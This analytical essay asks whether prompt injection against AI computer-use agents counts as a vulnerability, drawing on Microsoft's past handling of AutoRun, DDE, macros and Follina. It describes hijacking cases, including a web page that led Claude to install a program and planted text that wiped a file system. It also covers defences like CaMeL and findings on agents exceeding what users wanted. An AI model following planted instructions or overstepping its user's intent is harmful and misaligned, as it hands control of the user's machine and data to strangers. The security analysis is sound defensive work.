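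Real attempts are seldom independent, as Fable 5's results show. With an independent 2.5% chance of success per attempt, 200 attempts would have produced at least one success in a given scenario about 99.4% of the time, and the attacker would almost certainly have broken at least 13 of the 14 scenarios. Instead, its 70 or so successes all came in six scenarios, and all five successes against Opus 5 came in one. Some set-ups are harder to attack than others, and an attacker that keeps rewording one trick makes fewer independent attempts than the total. The simple formula therefore overstates the danger for a user with a resistant set-up.

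Dependence between attempts doesn't reduce the average number of hijackings, though. At a rate of 0.5%, 1,000 attempts produce five on average, whether or not the attempts are independent. In the extreme case, all 1,000 succeed or fail together, so the attacker has a 0.5% chance of hijacking every agent at once and otherwise hijacks none. Many customers use identical copies of a model, so a vendor has reason to worry about such rare but widespread failures.

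An attacker who learns from failures can also raise the success rate during an attack. David C advises developers to log failed actions because attackers will probably have to refine an injection before it works.

### Keeping a stranger's text away from the plan

Because a low rate is not a guarantee, some researchers have looked for one in the design of the system around the model. The best-known attempt is CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and the Swiss university ETH published in 2025. They designed the system so that the model that plans the work never reads untrusted text, instead of trying to make a model better at recognising instructions.

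Suppose a user asks an agent to send some meeting notes to a colleague whose address is in an earlier email. In CaMeL, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, a planning model reads the request and writes a short program to find the email, extract the address, and send the notes there. A second model, which cannot use tools, reads the email and returns an address. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It tags the address to track where the information came from and where it may go. Before each action, it checks the tags against rules written in ordinary code.

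An instruction planted in the email reaches only the second model, so it cannot add a step to the program, but it can still make that model return the attacker's address. Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to separate the two models left this gap open. CaMeL's tags and rules are meant to close it, for instance by blocking private notes from being sent to an address that arrived in a stranger's email. The protection depends on the rules, which someone has to write. If they allow notes to go to any address found in the inbox, the attacker can still get the notes.

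CaMeL was much more secure than three simpler defences on AgentDojo, a public set of tests in which agents do everyday tasks by calling tools. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that this came at a "comparatively modest utility cost", meaning that the agent could still do most of its work.

Computer use is harder to protect in this way because an agent's planner normally looks at the screen before choosing each action, so it also reads whatever an attacker has put there. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that writes the whole plan before any model looks at the screen. The plan has branches for every situation the planner expects, such as a login page or a pop-up notice. While the agent works, a separate perception model looks at the screen, and what it finds determines which branch the agent follows.

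With this design, text on the screen cannot add a new action. If Claude had worked this way in October 2024, Rehberger's web page could not have made it install a program unless the plan for visiting the page already included downloading and running one. The attacker can still try to influence which branch of the plan the agent follows. Foerster and colleagues call this Branch Steering and give the example of sending the agent to a malicious website. They conclude that planning in advance needs additional defences against it.

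The main drawback is reduced flexibility. A planner that has not seen the screen must account for every window and error message in advance. If an unplanned one appears, the agent cannot adapt as Claude did in Rehberger's demonstration.

For some requests, an agent cannot plan its actions in advance. In LayerX's demonstration, for example, the agent had to read the calendar events to learn what needed doing. For such cases, David C recommends a simpler rule, which came out of an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, a model's privileges should drop to those of the person whose text it is processing. An agent that had just read a stranger's calendar entry could then summarise it but not run commands.

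Limits on an agent's actions can fail too. Fogel warned that lists of approved commands had made some attacks easier, because the commands the agent needed were already approved. In other cases, according to Poireault, an agent's own output had redefined the limits of its sandbox. Fogel also described a Meta rule that allows agents working without human approval to have at most two of the three elements of Willison's "lethal trifecta". Fogel called the rule helpful but incomplete, because researchers had demonstrated attacks that worked with only two.

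The vendors are right that no known patch makes a general-purpose computer-use agent immune to prompt injection without making it less capable. But they could rule out a large share of these attacks by giving up some capability, at least for tasks that an agent can plan in advance. Where they have not done so, the risk remains partly because they chose to keep that capability and partly because of a technical limit.

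### Does it have to be fixable to be a vulnerability?

Michael Bargury, the Zenity co-founder who writes as mbgsec, wrote in 2025, "It's not a bug, it's a design choice." He places every agent on a spectrum between power and risk, and says Operator and Claude's computer use maximise power, "to be used at one's own peril". He thinks blocking one planted prompt creates an illusion of security, because researchers will find another, often on the same day.

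Bargury would treat injections like malware. A general-purpose computer can run harmful programs as well as useful ones, and nobody reports each new virus to Microsoft as a flaw in Windows. Security teams publish the virus's digital fingerprint so that others can recognise it. The comparison partly supports the vendors' third step, since people accept that a useful machine can have an inherent weakness.

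But calling something a design choice makes the designer responsible for it. Bargury complains that vendors make choices "which users are forced to live with", and wants researchers to report problems in an agent's architecture because vendors can take risks without realising it. When Zenity published its attack on Comet, Bargury called the problem "an inherent vulnerability", which suggests that he excludes only the individual prompts from the term.

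Joseph Thacker, who hunts for bugs in AI products, argues in *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability* that the injection is usually only a way of delivering an attack, and that the real flaw is what the product lets the model do next. Thacker's rough personal estimate is that this is true in about 95% of cases. In Thacker's examples, a planted message might make an assistant that reads email leak a summary by displaying an image from the attacker's server, sending an email or opening a web address. The maker can address these routes, respectively, by blocking images from unknown sites, requiring approval for outgoing mail, and letting the assistant open only addresses the user has supplied.

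This gives vendors more to fix, because each route is a separate bug. Thacker objects to bounty staff who close reports as duplicates just because they all mention prompt injection. Thacker acknowledges losing money when this happens, but the objection is sound if the reports need different fixes. It applies to Google's decision to list data theft from Antigravity through "multiple vectors" as a single known issue.

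According to Thacker, the bug in Rehberger's 2024 demonstration was that Claude could download and start an unknown program without anyone's approval. OpenAI later restricted Atlas in ways that block this kind of action. Limiting an agent's actions this way is harder when it controls a whole desktop, because it has so many ways to change something or send data out, and approving every click would take a person about as much effort as doing the work.

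Thacker recognises a similar difficulty in the remaining 5% of cases. One example is an AI system that reads security logs and raises alerts. An attacker who can write to the logs might make it ignore a real threat, and the only sure protection would be for a person to check everything, which would defeat the system's purpose. Thacker advises doing one's best and accepting the risk, but thinks prompt injection probably should count as a vulnerability in its own right in these cases. Thacker therefore applies the word "vulnerability" to the cases that are hardest to fix, which is the opposite of what the vendors' argument requires.

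Others judge by whether a security property has failed. Someone who hands a computer to an agent expects that strangers will not be able to direct the agent. If a stranger can, the agent has failed to protect the user's control of the machine, whether the cause is a faulty line of code or the way a model handles text. OpenAI expresses the same expectation when it tells developers that text on a page "cannot grant permission or override the user's instructions".

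David C holds this view while being pessimistic about a fix. In the NCSC post, David C repeatedly calls prompt injection a "class of vulnerability" but warns that it will remain a residual risk that no product can fully remove. The post classifies the attack as a "confused deputy" problem, the kind of failure that Martin saw in Claude. An ordinary confused deputy can be repaired, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable". The standard definitions of a vulnerability also do not require a patch to exist, and the one Microsoft uses allows for removing a function altogether. Software makers have also kept patching individual flaws in classes of vulnerability that they never eliminated.

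It would be odd to count a weakness as a vulnerability only when someone can patch it. The same behaviour would become a vulnerability on the day a researcher found a remedy, even though attackers could do nothing new. Vendors would also have less reason to look for remedies, since finding one would turn the weakness into a vulnerability they had to fix.

For these reasons, fixability does not decide whether prompt injection is a vulnerability, but it does affect what a vendor can reasonably be expected to do. A 90-day deadline makes sense for a hole in a sandbox, but not for the inability of language models to separate instructions from data. For the latter, David C recommends using ordinary code to limit what the system can do, and distrusting any product whose maker claims to "stop" prompt injection. A system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk "may not be a good use case for LLMs".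 A vendor that has no patch can therefore still restrict or withhold a feature, rather than only warn about it.

### OpenAI's comparison with scams

OpenAI supports its view that prompt injection is a permanent problem by comparing it with "scams and social engineering on the web", which nobody has fully solved either. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls this comparison misleading. It argues that scams exploit human weaknesses such as inattention and trust, which people can learn to resist, while prompt injection exploits a technical flaw in the model that OpenAI is responsible for fixing. In its view, equating the two shifts responsibility to users, or at least implies that it is acceptable for agents to fall for scams because people do.

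The objection is partly unfair to the December post. OpenAI made the comparison to explain why it expects attackers to keep adapting, and most of the post describes its own work on the agent, with advice for users only at the end. The comparison also describes the attacks fairly well, since Rehberger thought about how criminals trick people to come up with a page that worked. Models, like people, can also learn to resist manipulation, as the falling attack success rates show.

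But prompt injection differs from scams in a way that matters for who should act. People vary, so a scam that fools one person may fail on the next, whereas an injection that works on one copy of an agent may work on every copy in the same set-up. A scam victim can be more careful next time, but the owner of a hijacked agent has to wait for OpenAI to retrain it. OpenAI can retrain all the copies at once, as it did in December.

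## How did software vendors handle reports of remote code execution before AI agents?

A software maker can also fix every copy of its product at once by sending out an update. Large vendors began doing this routinely only after years of public embarrassment, and they never did it for everything. Microsoft, which has published unusually full records of its decisions, has several times treated a way of running an attacker's code as a feature and then restricted it anyway.

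### How patching became the norm

In the early 1990s, people who found a flaw usually told the vendor or CERT/CC privately, and CERT/CC kept quiet until the vendor had a fix. Vendors had little reason to hurry, because customers didn't know about the flaws and so didn't ask for fixes. From 1993, researchers who had lost patience could publish the details on the Bugtraq mailing list. Vendors still played down many reports. The Boston hacker group L0pht quoted a Microsoft comment on its website that dismissed one flaw as theoretical, and added that L0pht had been making the theoretical practical since 1992.

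In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the security engineer Ross Anderson described the industry's approach as shipping a product on Tuesday and getting it right by version 3, and argued that this was economically rational. The first product to attract customers and outside developers often keeps them, so a company that delays a release to make it safer may lose the market to one that doesn't. If Anderson was right, appeals to conscience would achieve little until insecurity hurt vendors financially.

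Publicity put more pressure on vendors once people could agree on which flaw they were discussing. Security tools from different companies used different names for the same flaw, so a customer couldn't easily tell whether two alerts described the same problem. MITRE launched the CVE list in September 1999, with 321 entries, to give each flaw a single name. A year later, CERT/CC announced that it would normally publish flaws 45 days after the first report, whether or not the vendor had a patch.

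In July 2001 the Code Red worm infected hundreds of thousands of web servers whose operators had not installed a patch Microsoft had released a month earlier. That December, Michael Howard, co-author of a book on secure programming, spent two hours explaining vulnerabilities to Bill Gates and left him a copy of the book. Howard describes the meeting in Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 Years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022). Gates read the book within days, and on 15 January 2002 he sent all employees a memo on what he called Trustworthy Computing.

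The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) printed Bill Gates's memo in full. When Microsoft had to choose between adding features and resolving security issues, Gates wrote, "we need to choose security." He also wanted products to emphasise security "right out of the box", a promise that covered default settings as well as patches. He cited changes to Outlook, Microsoft's email program, that protected people from viruses as a good example. The Register scoffed that those changes had taken "years of grinding public humiliation". Schneier on Security's *Results, Not Resolutions* (2002) responded that trust "has to be earned" and explained how to judge whether Microsoft was making progress.

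In October 2003, after another worm had spread through a flaw that already had a patch, Microsoft began releasing its patches on the second Tuesday of each month so that administrators could plan for them. Researchers and vendors gradually settled on coordinated disclosure, in which the researcher reports a flaw privately and gives the vendor time to fix it before publishing. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, set a 90-day deadline when it began in 2014. In January 2015 it published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft planned to patch it. Microsoft objected that customers might suffer. Project Zero added a short grace period but kept the deadline.

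Vendors were slower to apply these habits to products they ran on their own servers. Krebs on Security (2022) describes complaints from two security companies, Orca and Tenable, about flaws in Synapse, part of Microsoft's Azure cloud. Orca got around Microsoft's first two fixes before a third worked. Amit Yoran, Tenable's chief executive, said Microsoft had privately admitted how serious the problem was only after 89 days and a warning that Tenable would go public. Microsoft also hadn't told its customers, who couldn't check whether anyone had attacked them before the fix. Aonan Guan makes much the same complaint about unannounced fixes to coding agents, but the practice is older than those agents. In 2024 Microsoft began issuing CVEs for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers had nothing to install.

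### What Microsoft promises to fix in Windows

In June 2018, Microsoft circulated draft criteria for deciding which security flaws in Windows to fix, and it published the first final version that September. Microsoft said it wanted researchers to know in advance which reports would lead to an update. The two tests are whether a flaw violates a security boundary or security feature, and whether it is severe enough to warrant an update.

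The current criteria, revised in May 2026, name ten boundaries. One is the network boundary, which is meant to stop unauthorised outsiders from accessing or tampering with the code and data on a customer's device. Others separate one user from another, or a website from the rest of the computer. Microsoft also intends to fix flaws in 11 groups of security features, such as the disk encryption program BitLocker, because it does not expect design limitations to keep them from doing their job. Even for these, it promises a fix only "where commercially reasonable" and reserves the right to make exceptions.

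Microsoft makes no such commitment for another 16 protections, which it calls defence-in-depth features. These make an attack harder but have known limits. Microsoft argues that defeating one poses no direct risk by itself, because the attacker must also break a boundary or trick a person. By default it issues no update for a bypass, though it may improve the feature in a later version of Windows and pays bounties for some bypasses.

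User Account Control (UAC), which arrived with Windows Vista in 2007, is the best known of the 16. It runs most programs with limited rights and shows a prompt before one of them gains administrator rights, which allow changes to the whole system. Mark Russinovich, a technical fellow at Microsoft, explained that UAC made compromises for compatibility and convenience. Neowin quotes him as writing that potential attacks on it, "regardless of ease or scope, are not security bugs".

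Researchers who reported ways to bypass User Account Control (UAC) got the same answer from Microsoft for years. One complained on Bugtraq in 2015 that Microsoft had refused a report because UAC "isn't considered a security boundary". Pieri (2015) replied that Microsoft was right, and that the purpose of UAC was to annoy users until software makers fixed their bad code.

The policy had drawbacks. Google Project Zero's *Windows Administrator Protection*, published in January 2026, mentions a public collection of 81 techniques for getting past UAC. Microsoft had silently fixed some of them, but others still worked, and malware regularly used known ones. Many years earlier, the Project Zero researcher had noticed another potential weakness, but it never quite worked against UAC, and because UAC was not a boundary "there was no point reporting it". When Microsoft built a replacement for UAC,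 that weakness became a practical way to attack the new system.

Microsoft's *Administrator protection* calls UAC's replacement "a new security boundary" and commits the company to fixing reported security bugs. By default, a bypass of UAC would have received no update. The Project Zero researcher found nine ways around the replacement, and Microsoft fixed them all. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-42829* (2026) records another bypass, published in June with a severity of 7.8 out of 10. But Microsoft took nearly 19 years to make this promise, and customers can't yet rely on it. Microsoft disabled the feature in December 2025 because of a compatibility problem, and its documentation says only that the feature will be available "soon". The servicing criteria do not list it among the ten boundaries.

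UAC is an imperfect precedent for a vendor that calls one of its agent's controls a convenience. Someone who bypasses UAC already has a program running on the computer, whereas a prompt injection can be how the attacker gets one running. Microsoft leaves UAC alone because the attacker needs something else as well, which is much less reassuring when the injection supplies it.

The Windows criteria were not written for agents, and people could apply them either way. If a web page makes an agent install a stranger's program, an outsider has tampered with the device, which sounds like a breach of the network boundary. The vendor could answer that the agent made the change and that the user had authorised the agent. Microsoft accepts a similar argument for a feature that restricts which programs may run. It will fix ways around that restriction, except those that misuse a program the customer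 has permitted.

### When running code was a feature

#### AutoRun

AutoRun let Windows start a program from a disc or USB stick when someone inserted it, without the user's permission. Worms had spread through AutoRun for more than a decade by the time Microsoft changed the default for all supported versions of Windows, according to The Register (2011).

In April 2009 Microsoft announced that Windows 7 would stop doing this for USB sticks. In November it offered the same change to people with older versions of Windows, but they had to find and install it themselves. Microsoft sent the change through Windows Update in February 2011, 22 months after the announcement.

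Microsoft still denied that it was fixing a vulnerability. In *Deeper insight into the Security Advisory 967940 update*, Shostack (2011) wrote for Microsoft that a vulnerability is accidental functionality, whereas AutoRun was there by design. Microsoft therefore labelled the change an "Important, non-security update", but released it with that month's security patches. Shostack added that a security update should fix a problem and all its known variants, and this update did not change how AutoRun worked for CDs and DVDs.

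Microsoft changed the AutoRun default despite an argument much like the one several AI companies now make about prompt injection. It had been studying how Windows computers got infected and found that a lot of malware used AutoRun. It consulted the companies whose products depended on the feature, some of which objected, and gave customers a tool for reversing the change.

Microsoft's *Autorun-Related Malware Declines and the June 2011 Security Bulletin Release* (2011) reports that by May 2011, infections by AutoRun-abusing malware per scanned computer were down 59% from 2010 on Windows XP and 74% on Vista. Computerworld's *Windows XP, Vista AutoRun update reduces malware infections by 82%* (2011) puts the largest fall since the start of the year at 82%. These are before-and-after comparisons, so other changes may have contributed. Shostack had also warned that such malware usually had several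 ways to spread, and that nobody could tell how many infections AutoRun had caused. Still, large falls on both systems within four months of the update are fairly good evidence that it worked.

#### DDE links in Office

Dynamic Data Exchange (DDE) is an old method for sharing live data between programs, so that a figure in a Word report can change when a spreadsheet does. An attacker could also use it to make a document start a program. The security company SensePost reported this to Microsoft on 23 August 2017, and Microsoft reproduced it the same day. On 26 September, Microsoft replied that this was a feature and that it would take no further action beyond considering a change for the next version. SensePost published this timeline on 9 October in *Macro-less Code Exec in MSWord* (2017).

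Attackers were using the technique by the next day, according to CyberScoop's *Researchers say this attack is a bad bug*. Sergio Caltagirone, a former head of threat intelligence at Microsoft, defended Microsoft's refusal, arguing that a feature supports a legitimate use, while a vulnerability lets an adversary make a product do something it is not supposed to do. Switching DDE off would break every business process that relied on it. SensePost's Dominic White replied, "For the purposes of exploitation, there is no difference", and called the distinction shorthand for Microsoft's private decisions about risk.

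Word warned users with two prompts before the attacker's program could run, but users had not learned to associate those prompts with malware (Sophos News, 2017). Sophos, a security company, called the result remote code execution.

Microsoft then published more advice. In an advisory of 8 November, Microsoft (2017) strongly recommended caution with suspicious attachments and explained how to turn off automatic updating of links. Word users had to do this by editing the Windows registry, a database of system settings, and Microsoft warned that mistakes there could force them to reinstall the operating system. Few office workers would have followed that advice, and an attacker could succeed by reaching a single worker who hadn't.

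On 12 December, 77 days after the refusal, Microsoft released an update that disabled DDE in Word and called it a defence-in-depth measure. Kolsek (2017), in *42 Days After Our Micropatch*, pointed out that 0patch, a small outside company, had released its own patch for Word six weeks earlier. One of the article's sections is headed "Yes, It's Okay Now To Call This 'A Vulnerability'".

Microsoft took far longer to block the attack by default in Excel than in Word. Excel depends more heavily on DDE, so a change was likely to disrupt more people. In January 2018 Microsoft gave Excel users settings for blocking DDE but did not change the default. It changed the default for Office 365 customers in August 2019 and for all supported versions in January 2022, according to the revision notes of Microsoft (2017). Some Excel users had to protect themselves for more than four years after Microsoft called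 DDE a feature.

#### Macros

Macros are small programs stored inside documents that automate repetitive work. They became a notorious way to spread malware in the late 1990s, and TechTarget's *Microsoft disables VBA macros by default* traces the problem to the Melissa virus, which spread by email in March 1999. Office began asking users before running a macro, so attackers wrote documents that persuaded people to agree. Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, a bug-bounty programme, told TechTarget that users had a history of clicking on any warning.

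In February 2022, about 23 years after the Melissa macro virus, Microsoft announced that five Office programs would block macros in files from the internet by default, saying it needed to make them harder to enable. An optional setting to block them had existed for years, but Sophos' *Office macro security on again off again feature now back on again* says small businesses and home users could not easily turn it on. Microsoft paused the change that July and resumed it within weeks.

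Attackers began switching methods before the block had reached everyone. Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* (2022) found that their use of macro-enabled attachments fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. Over the same months, campaigns using certain other file types rose by nearly 175%, and one of those types, the Windows shortcut, became almost 18 times as common. The figures show that a new default can make attackers abandon a method they had used for two decades, and that they will look for another. They don't measure how many people the change protected, because Proofpoint, which sells email security, counted attackers' campaigns rather than infected computers.

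The block also relies on a label called Mark of the Web, which Windows attaches to files from the internet. Some of the other file types let attackers deliver a document without the label. Microsoft lists the label among its 16 defence-in-depth features, so by default the company does not patch bypasses. In November 2022 it made an exception and patched two, one of which attackers were already using.

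#### Follina

Follina was a vulnerability that let a Word document run an attacker's code through a Windows support tool. A researcher reported it to Microsoft on 12 April 2022 and said that attackers were already using it. Microsoft closed the report nine days later, according to *Follina. Unpatched Microsoft Office zero-day vulnerability exploited in the wild* (Cluley, 2022). SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Confirms Exploitation of ‘Follina’ Zero-Day Vulnerability* reports that Microsoft had decided it was "not a security related issue".

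Another researcher drew public attention to the malicious document on 27 May. Microsoft assigned a CVE three days later and released a patch on 14 June, 54 days after closing the report. In its guidance, Microsoft (2022) described the flaw it had dismissed in April as "a remote code execution vulnerability".

Kevin Beaumont, who named Follina, believes Microsoft could have fixed the flaw even earlier. According to Krebs on Security, Beaumont says researchers demonstrated the same problem in March 2021 using Teams, Microsoft's chat program. Microsoft quietly fixed Teams but not Office or the support tool, which attackers later reached through Word.

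#### How long each change took

| Feature | First refusal or warning | Change | Time between | Published effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoRun from USB sticks | April 2009: Microsoft announces a safer default for Windows 7 | February 2011: automatic update for older versions | 22 months, after more than a decade of abuse | Infections per scanned computer down 59% on XP and 74% on Vista |
| DDE in Word | 26 September 2017: "feature" | 12 December 2017: disabled | 77 days | None in Microsoft's advisories |
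| DDE in Excel | The same refusal | January 2022: off by default in all supported versions | More than 4 years | None in Microsoft's advisories |
| Office macros from the internet | March 1999: Melissa | 2022: blocked by default | About 23 years | Macro-enabled attachments down about 66%, other file types up |
| Follina | About 21 April 2022: report closed | 14 June 2022: patched | 54 days | None in Microsoft's guidance |

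The times are only roughly comparable because they are measured from different starting points. Microsoft acted fastest on Word's DDE links and Follina, where a public demonstration or attack had made its refusal to act look bad and relatively few customers needed the feature. It acted slowest on macros, which a great many businesses used every day.

### Flaws that nobody has eliminated

Vendors cannot eliminate memory-corruption bugs by switching off a feature, as Microsoft could with DDE, because every program needs memory. These bugs occur when a program reads or writes outside the space set aside for some data, which can let an attacker run code. Worms have exploited them since at least 1988. In 2019 Microsoft said that about 70% of the vulnerabilities to which it assigned a CVE each year were of this kind, and that the share had barely changed in more than a decade.

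Vendors kept issuing a CVE and a patch for each serious bug, rather than treating such bugs as a property of the technology and leaving them unrepaired. They also tried to limit the whole class with sandboxes, checks added by compilers (the tools that turn a programmer's code into a working program) and protections built into the operating system. Google has gone further by writing new Android code in languages that prevent most of these bugs. It reported that memory-safety bugs fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024.

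Data Execution Prevention, an operating-system protection, dealt with a confusion much like the one behind prompt injection. Processors used to treat anything in memory as a possible instruction, including data that a stranger had sent. The protection marks some regions of memory as data, which the processor will not run. Attackers found ways to misuse instructions already in the program instead, so the protection did not end this class of attack. Microsoft now lists it among its 16 unguaranteed features but still patches the individual memory bugs that break a boundary. In response to Guan's reports about coding agents, by contrast, vendors added partial defences but issued no CVE for the individual flaw.

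Spectre, which researchers disclosed in January 2018, is a closer match for a weakness that comes from the design. Modern processors guess which instructions a program will need and start on them early. When a guess is wrong, the processor discards the results but leaves traces that an attacker's program may be able to use to work out secret data. The guessing is deliberate and accounts for much of a processor's speed. CERT/CC at first advised people to replace their processors, then changed its advice to installing updates.

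Spectre shows what vendors can do about a weakness that they can't remove from products already in use, although it is not a precedent for remote code execution itself because it leaks data and does not run code. The flaws received CVEs, and makers of chips, operating systems and browsers all released partial defences. Microsoft expected these defences to slow recent PCs by a few per cent, older machines more noticeably, and some servers significantly. Partial defences for an agent would similarly make it interrupt users more often or limit what it can do without asking.

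### How far the comparison holds

Prompt injection works only some of the time, and AI vendors can fairly object that this distinguishes it from most conventional flaws. The difference is less sharp for attacks through macros and DDE, which worked only when a person clicked the right buttons. Microsoft changed the defaults even though the success of those attacks was also a matter of probability.

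Some attacks on memory are also a gamble. Operating systems often load a program's code at an unpredictable address so that attackers can't easily find it. If there are 256 possible positions and the attacker has to guess, one attempt succeeds with probability

1/256 ≈ 0.4%

A vendor would still patch a serious memory bug that an attacker could exploit only once in 256 tries, because a patient attacker can try again or move on to someone else. AI companies publish success rates in this range for attacks on their best-defended agents.

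The analogy is weaker for checking repairs. A programmer who corrects the faulty line behind a memory bug can usually explain why the bug is gone, and the attack that used it then fails every time. Retraining a model offers no such assurance, so an AI vendor would find it harder to write the usual advisory telling customers that a given version is safe.

AutoRun, DDE and macros all worked as their designers intended, so they had no faulty line of code to fix either. Attackers exploited them by supplying the content. Microsoft responded by changing the defaults, while letting people who needed the old behaviour restore it. An AI vendor can do the same without retraining its model. For example, it could block an agent's software from starting newly downloaded programs until the user turns that ability on.

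Choosing such a default is harder for a computer-use agent than for Word. Microsoft could separate most harmful macros from most useful ones by checking whether the file came from the internet, since businesses write many of their macros themselves. People want agents largely to work with websites and email from strangers, so blocking everything from the internet would defeat the purpose. The vendor would instead have to cut the agent's privileges after it reads such material, as David C advises, but some useful tasks would need those privileges.

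Vendors of coding agents have recently preferred looser defaults, such as Antigravity's recommended settings and Claude Code's Auto Mode. The history of macros supports Anthropic's point that human approval is fallible, since warnings failed for two decades. But Microsoft eventually responded by blocking the macros.

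## Is it fair to leave the risk to users of a product labelled experimental?

AI companies have often released computer-use agents as betas or research previews. This gives them a better excuse for relying on warnings than Microsoft had when macro viruses were infecting office computers, because Microsoft could not plausibly have called Word experimental.

### The case for the vendors

Someone who switches on an experimental computer-use agent has had a chance to read the warning that planted text might take it over, and then decides what it can access. In Claude's apps, according to Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), users can allow each kind of action, require approval for it or block it. For example, they could let Claude read a calendar at any time but make it ask before sending an invitation. Anthropic admits that its safeguards are "not a guarantee", so it asks customers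 to think carefully about tools, data and permissions.

The recommended precautions also work for people who take them. When Martin's attack wiped a file system in 2024, the files were in a container that Martin could rebuild. Anthropic takes similar precautions. Clinton (2026), the company's deputy security chief, reports in *Zero risk isn't the job* that an internal agent now writes more than half of the code submitted for review there. The agent works in temporary virtual machines, separated from the keys and accounts of Anthropic's live systems, and a person reviews the code before it is merged.

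Early release can also make a product safer. In response to questions from NIST in March, Anthropic (2026) said it first gave its Chrome extension to about a thousand Max subscribers, used what it learned from them to build safeguards, and then opened the extension to all paying users. Anthropic thinks that most attackers still make more money from phishing and ransomware than from hijacking agents, and that this makes it a good time to find weaknesses. Withholding agents also brings risks. Clinton warns that when companies forbid them, employees use them in secret, with no monitoring and usually no off switch.

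A command line is also dangerous, because it will delete every file its user tells it to, but people generally don't call that a vulnerability or argue that adults shouldn't be allowed to use it.

The comparison with the command line is the weakest of these arguments. A terminal is mainly dangerous to people who type the wrong thing. To misuse it, a stranger normally has to persuade the user to run something, so the user has a chance to refuse. With indirect prompt injection, an agent sometimes follows commands that a stranger has put in an email, and the user, as Anthropic told NIST, "never sees the malicious content".

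### Can people supervise an agent?

Vendors' warnings usually ask users to watch the agent or confirm its important actions. In August 2026 Anthropic published a large experiment on how well people do this, as part of its case for making Auto Mode the default in Claude Code.

A research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The company recorded whether the tester approved it, and nothing dangerous ran either way.

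The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Auto Mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, while people refused only six that the classifier allowed. The remaining figures follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
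| Person refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People therefore caught only about 5% of the commands that got past the classifier. If either could have stopped a command, the two together would have caught 943, or 89.6%, hardly more than the classifier alone. But users might check more carefully if they saw only a few prompts. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them before it starts work but only 3% of its requests to take a particular action. The testers also got worse with repetition, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

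Anthropic had an interest in this result because it wanted to change the default, and it reports that business customers using Auto Mode complete about 25% more code changes. The testers also had nothing of their own at risk, so they may have clicked faster than people protecting their own files. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%.

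An earlier test makes that last objection matter less. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from the company's own staff. It also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted. With so few actions, the true rate could plausibly be between about 10% and 30%. Anthropic acknowledged that for someone who carefully reviews every action, switching to Auto Mode is "arguably a regression".

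Few users seem to review that carefully. Anthropic found that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably harmless, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness. But 62% of users had used a mode that skips permission checks or told Claude to stop asking about terminal commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. The testers had nothing to lose, but that can't explain the behaviour of these users, who were working on real projects.

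Anthropic also examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in Auto Mode. This evidence is weaker because users and tasks may differ between the two modes, and a model graded the sessions.

Willison accepts the main finding, writing that "Confirmation fatigue is real", but points out that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands. He wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection, which this experiment did not test.

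Even if people guarding their own files rejected three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still approve about 59% of them. Supervising a computer-use agent is probably harder than the task in the experiment, which showed testers the command in writing and paused until they answered. Someone watching an agent click through windows has to notice the wrong click and stop it in time.

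Anthropic can't easily use this study to justify replacing human approval with Auto Mode and still rely on human attention elsewhere, as it does when it tells Cowork users to watch for suspicious behaviour. The remaining precaution is isolation, because Anthropic doesn't fully vouch for Auto Mode either. According to The Next Web, it told Rehberger that Auto Mode was no security guarantee.

### Does isolation suit the work that agents are sold for?

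Isolation protects people who aren't paying attention. Clinton considers a list of approved network destinations the strongest control against prompt injection. All traffic leaves through a proxy that the agent cannot reconfigure, so a hijacked agent can't send stolen data to the attacker unless the attacker can use one of the approved sites. Cowork's remote sessions include such a proxy, but Claude reaches the local machine directly when it uses the customer's own screen and files.

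For other users, isolation takes work. Anthropic describes sandboxing in Claude Code as "safe but high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new ability and anything that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. A programmer loses little by putting a copy of the code in a container, but an office worker can't do the same with an inbox, because the agent needs access to it to answer email.

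Yet vendors promote agents for this kind of work. The main example in Anthropic's April article is Claude filing receipts from a business trip. Claude reads each receipt, submits it through the company's expense system and, if the system flags a hotel charge, offers to look up the policy on a shared drive. The article also lists email and calendars among an agent's tools, and later illustrates prompt injection with a message that tells the agent to forward the user's last ten emails to an attacker. Anthropic advises Cowork users to keep computer use away from financial matters, and users might reasonably wonder whether that includes expense claims.

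There are compromises between full isolation and full access. If an agent handles email and also reads search results, Clinton recommends letting it write drafts but never send them without human review. The user would lose a little convenience, and an attacker could no longer leak data through outgoing email unless the reviewer missed it. Clinton gives this advice to companies' security chiefs and calls it "an excellent default", and a vendor could make it the default setting for all users.

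The label can also mislead people about how widely a product is used. When Anthropic wrote to NIST in March 2026, every paying user could install the Chrome extension, but the company still called it a research preview. That may have fairly described how finished the software was, but "preview" suggests a limited trial. The argument from gradual release, which is convincing for the first thousand subscribers, is much less convincing once every paying user can join.

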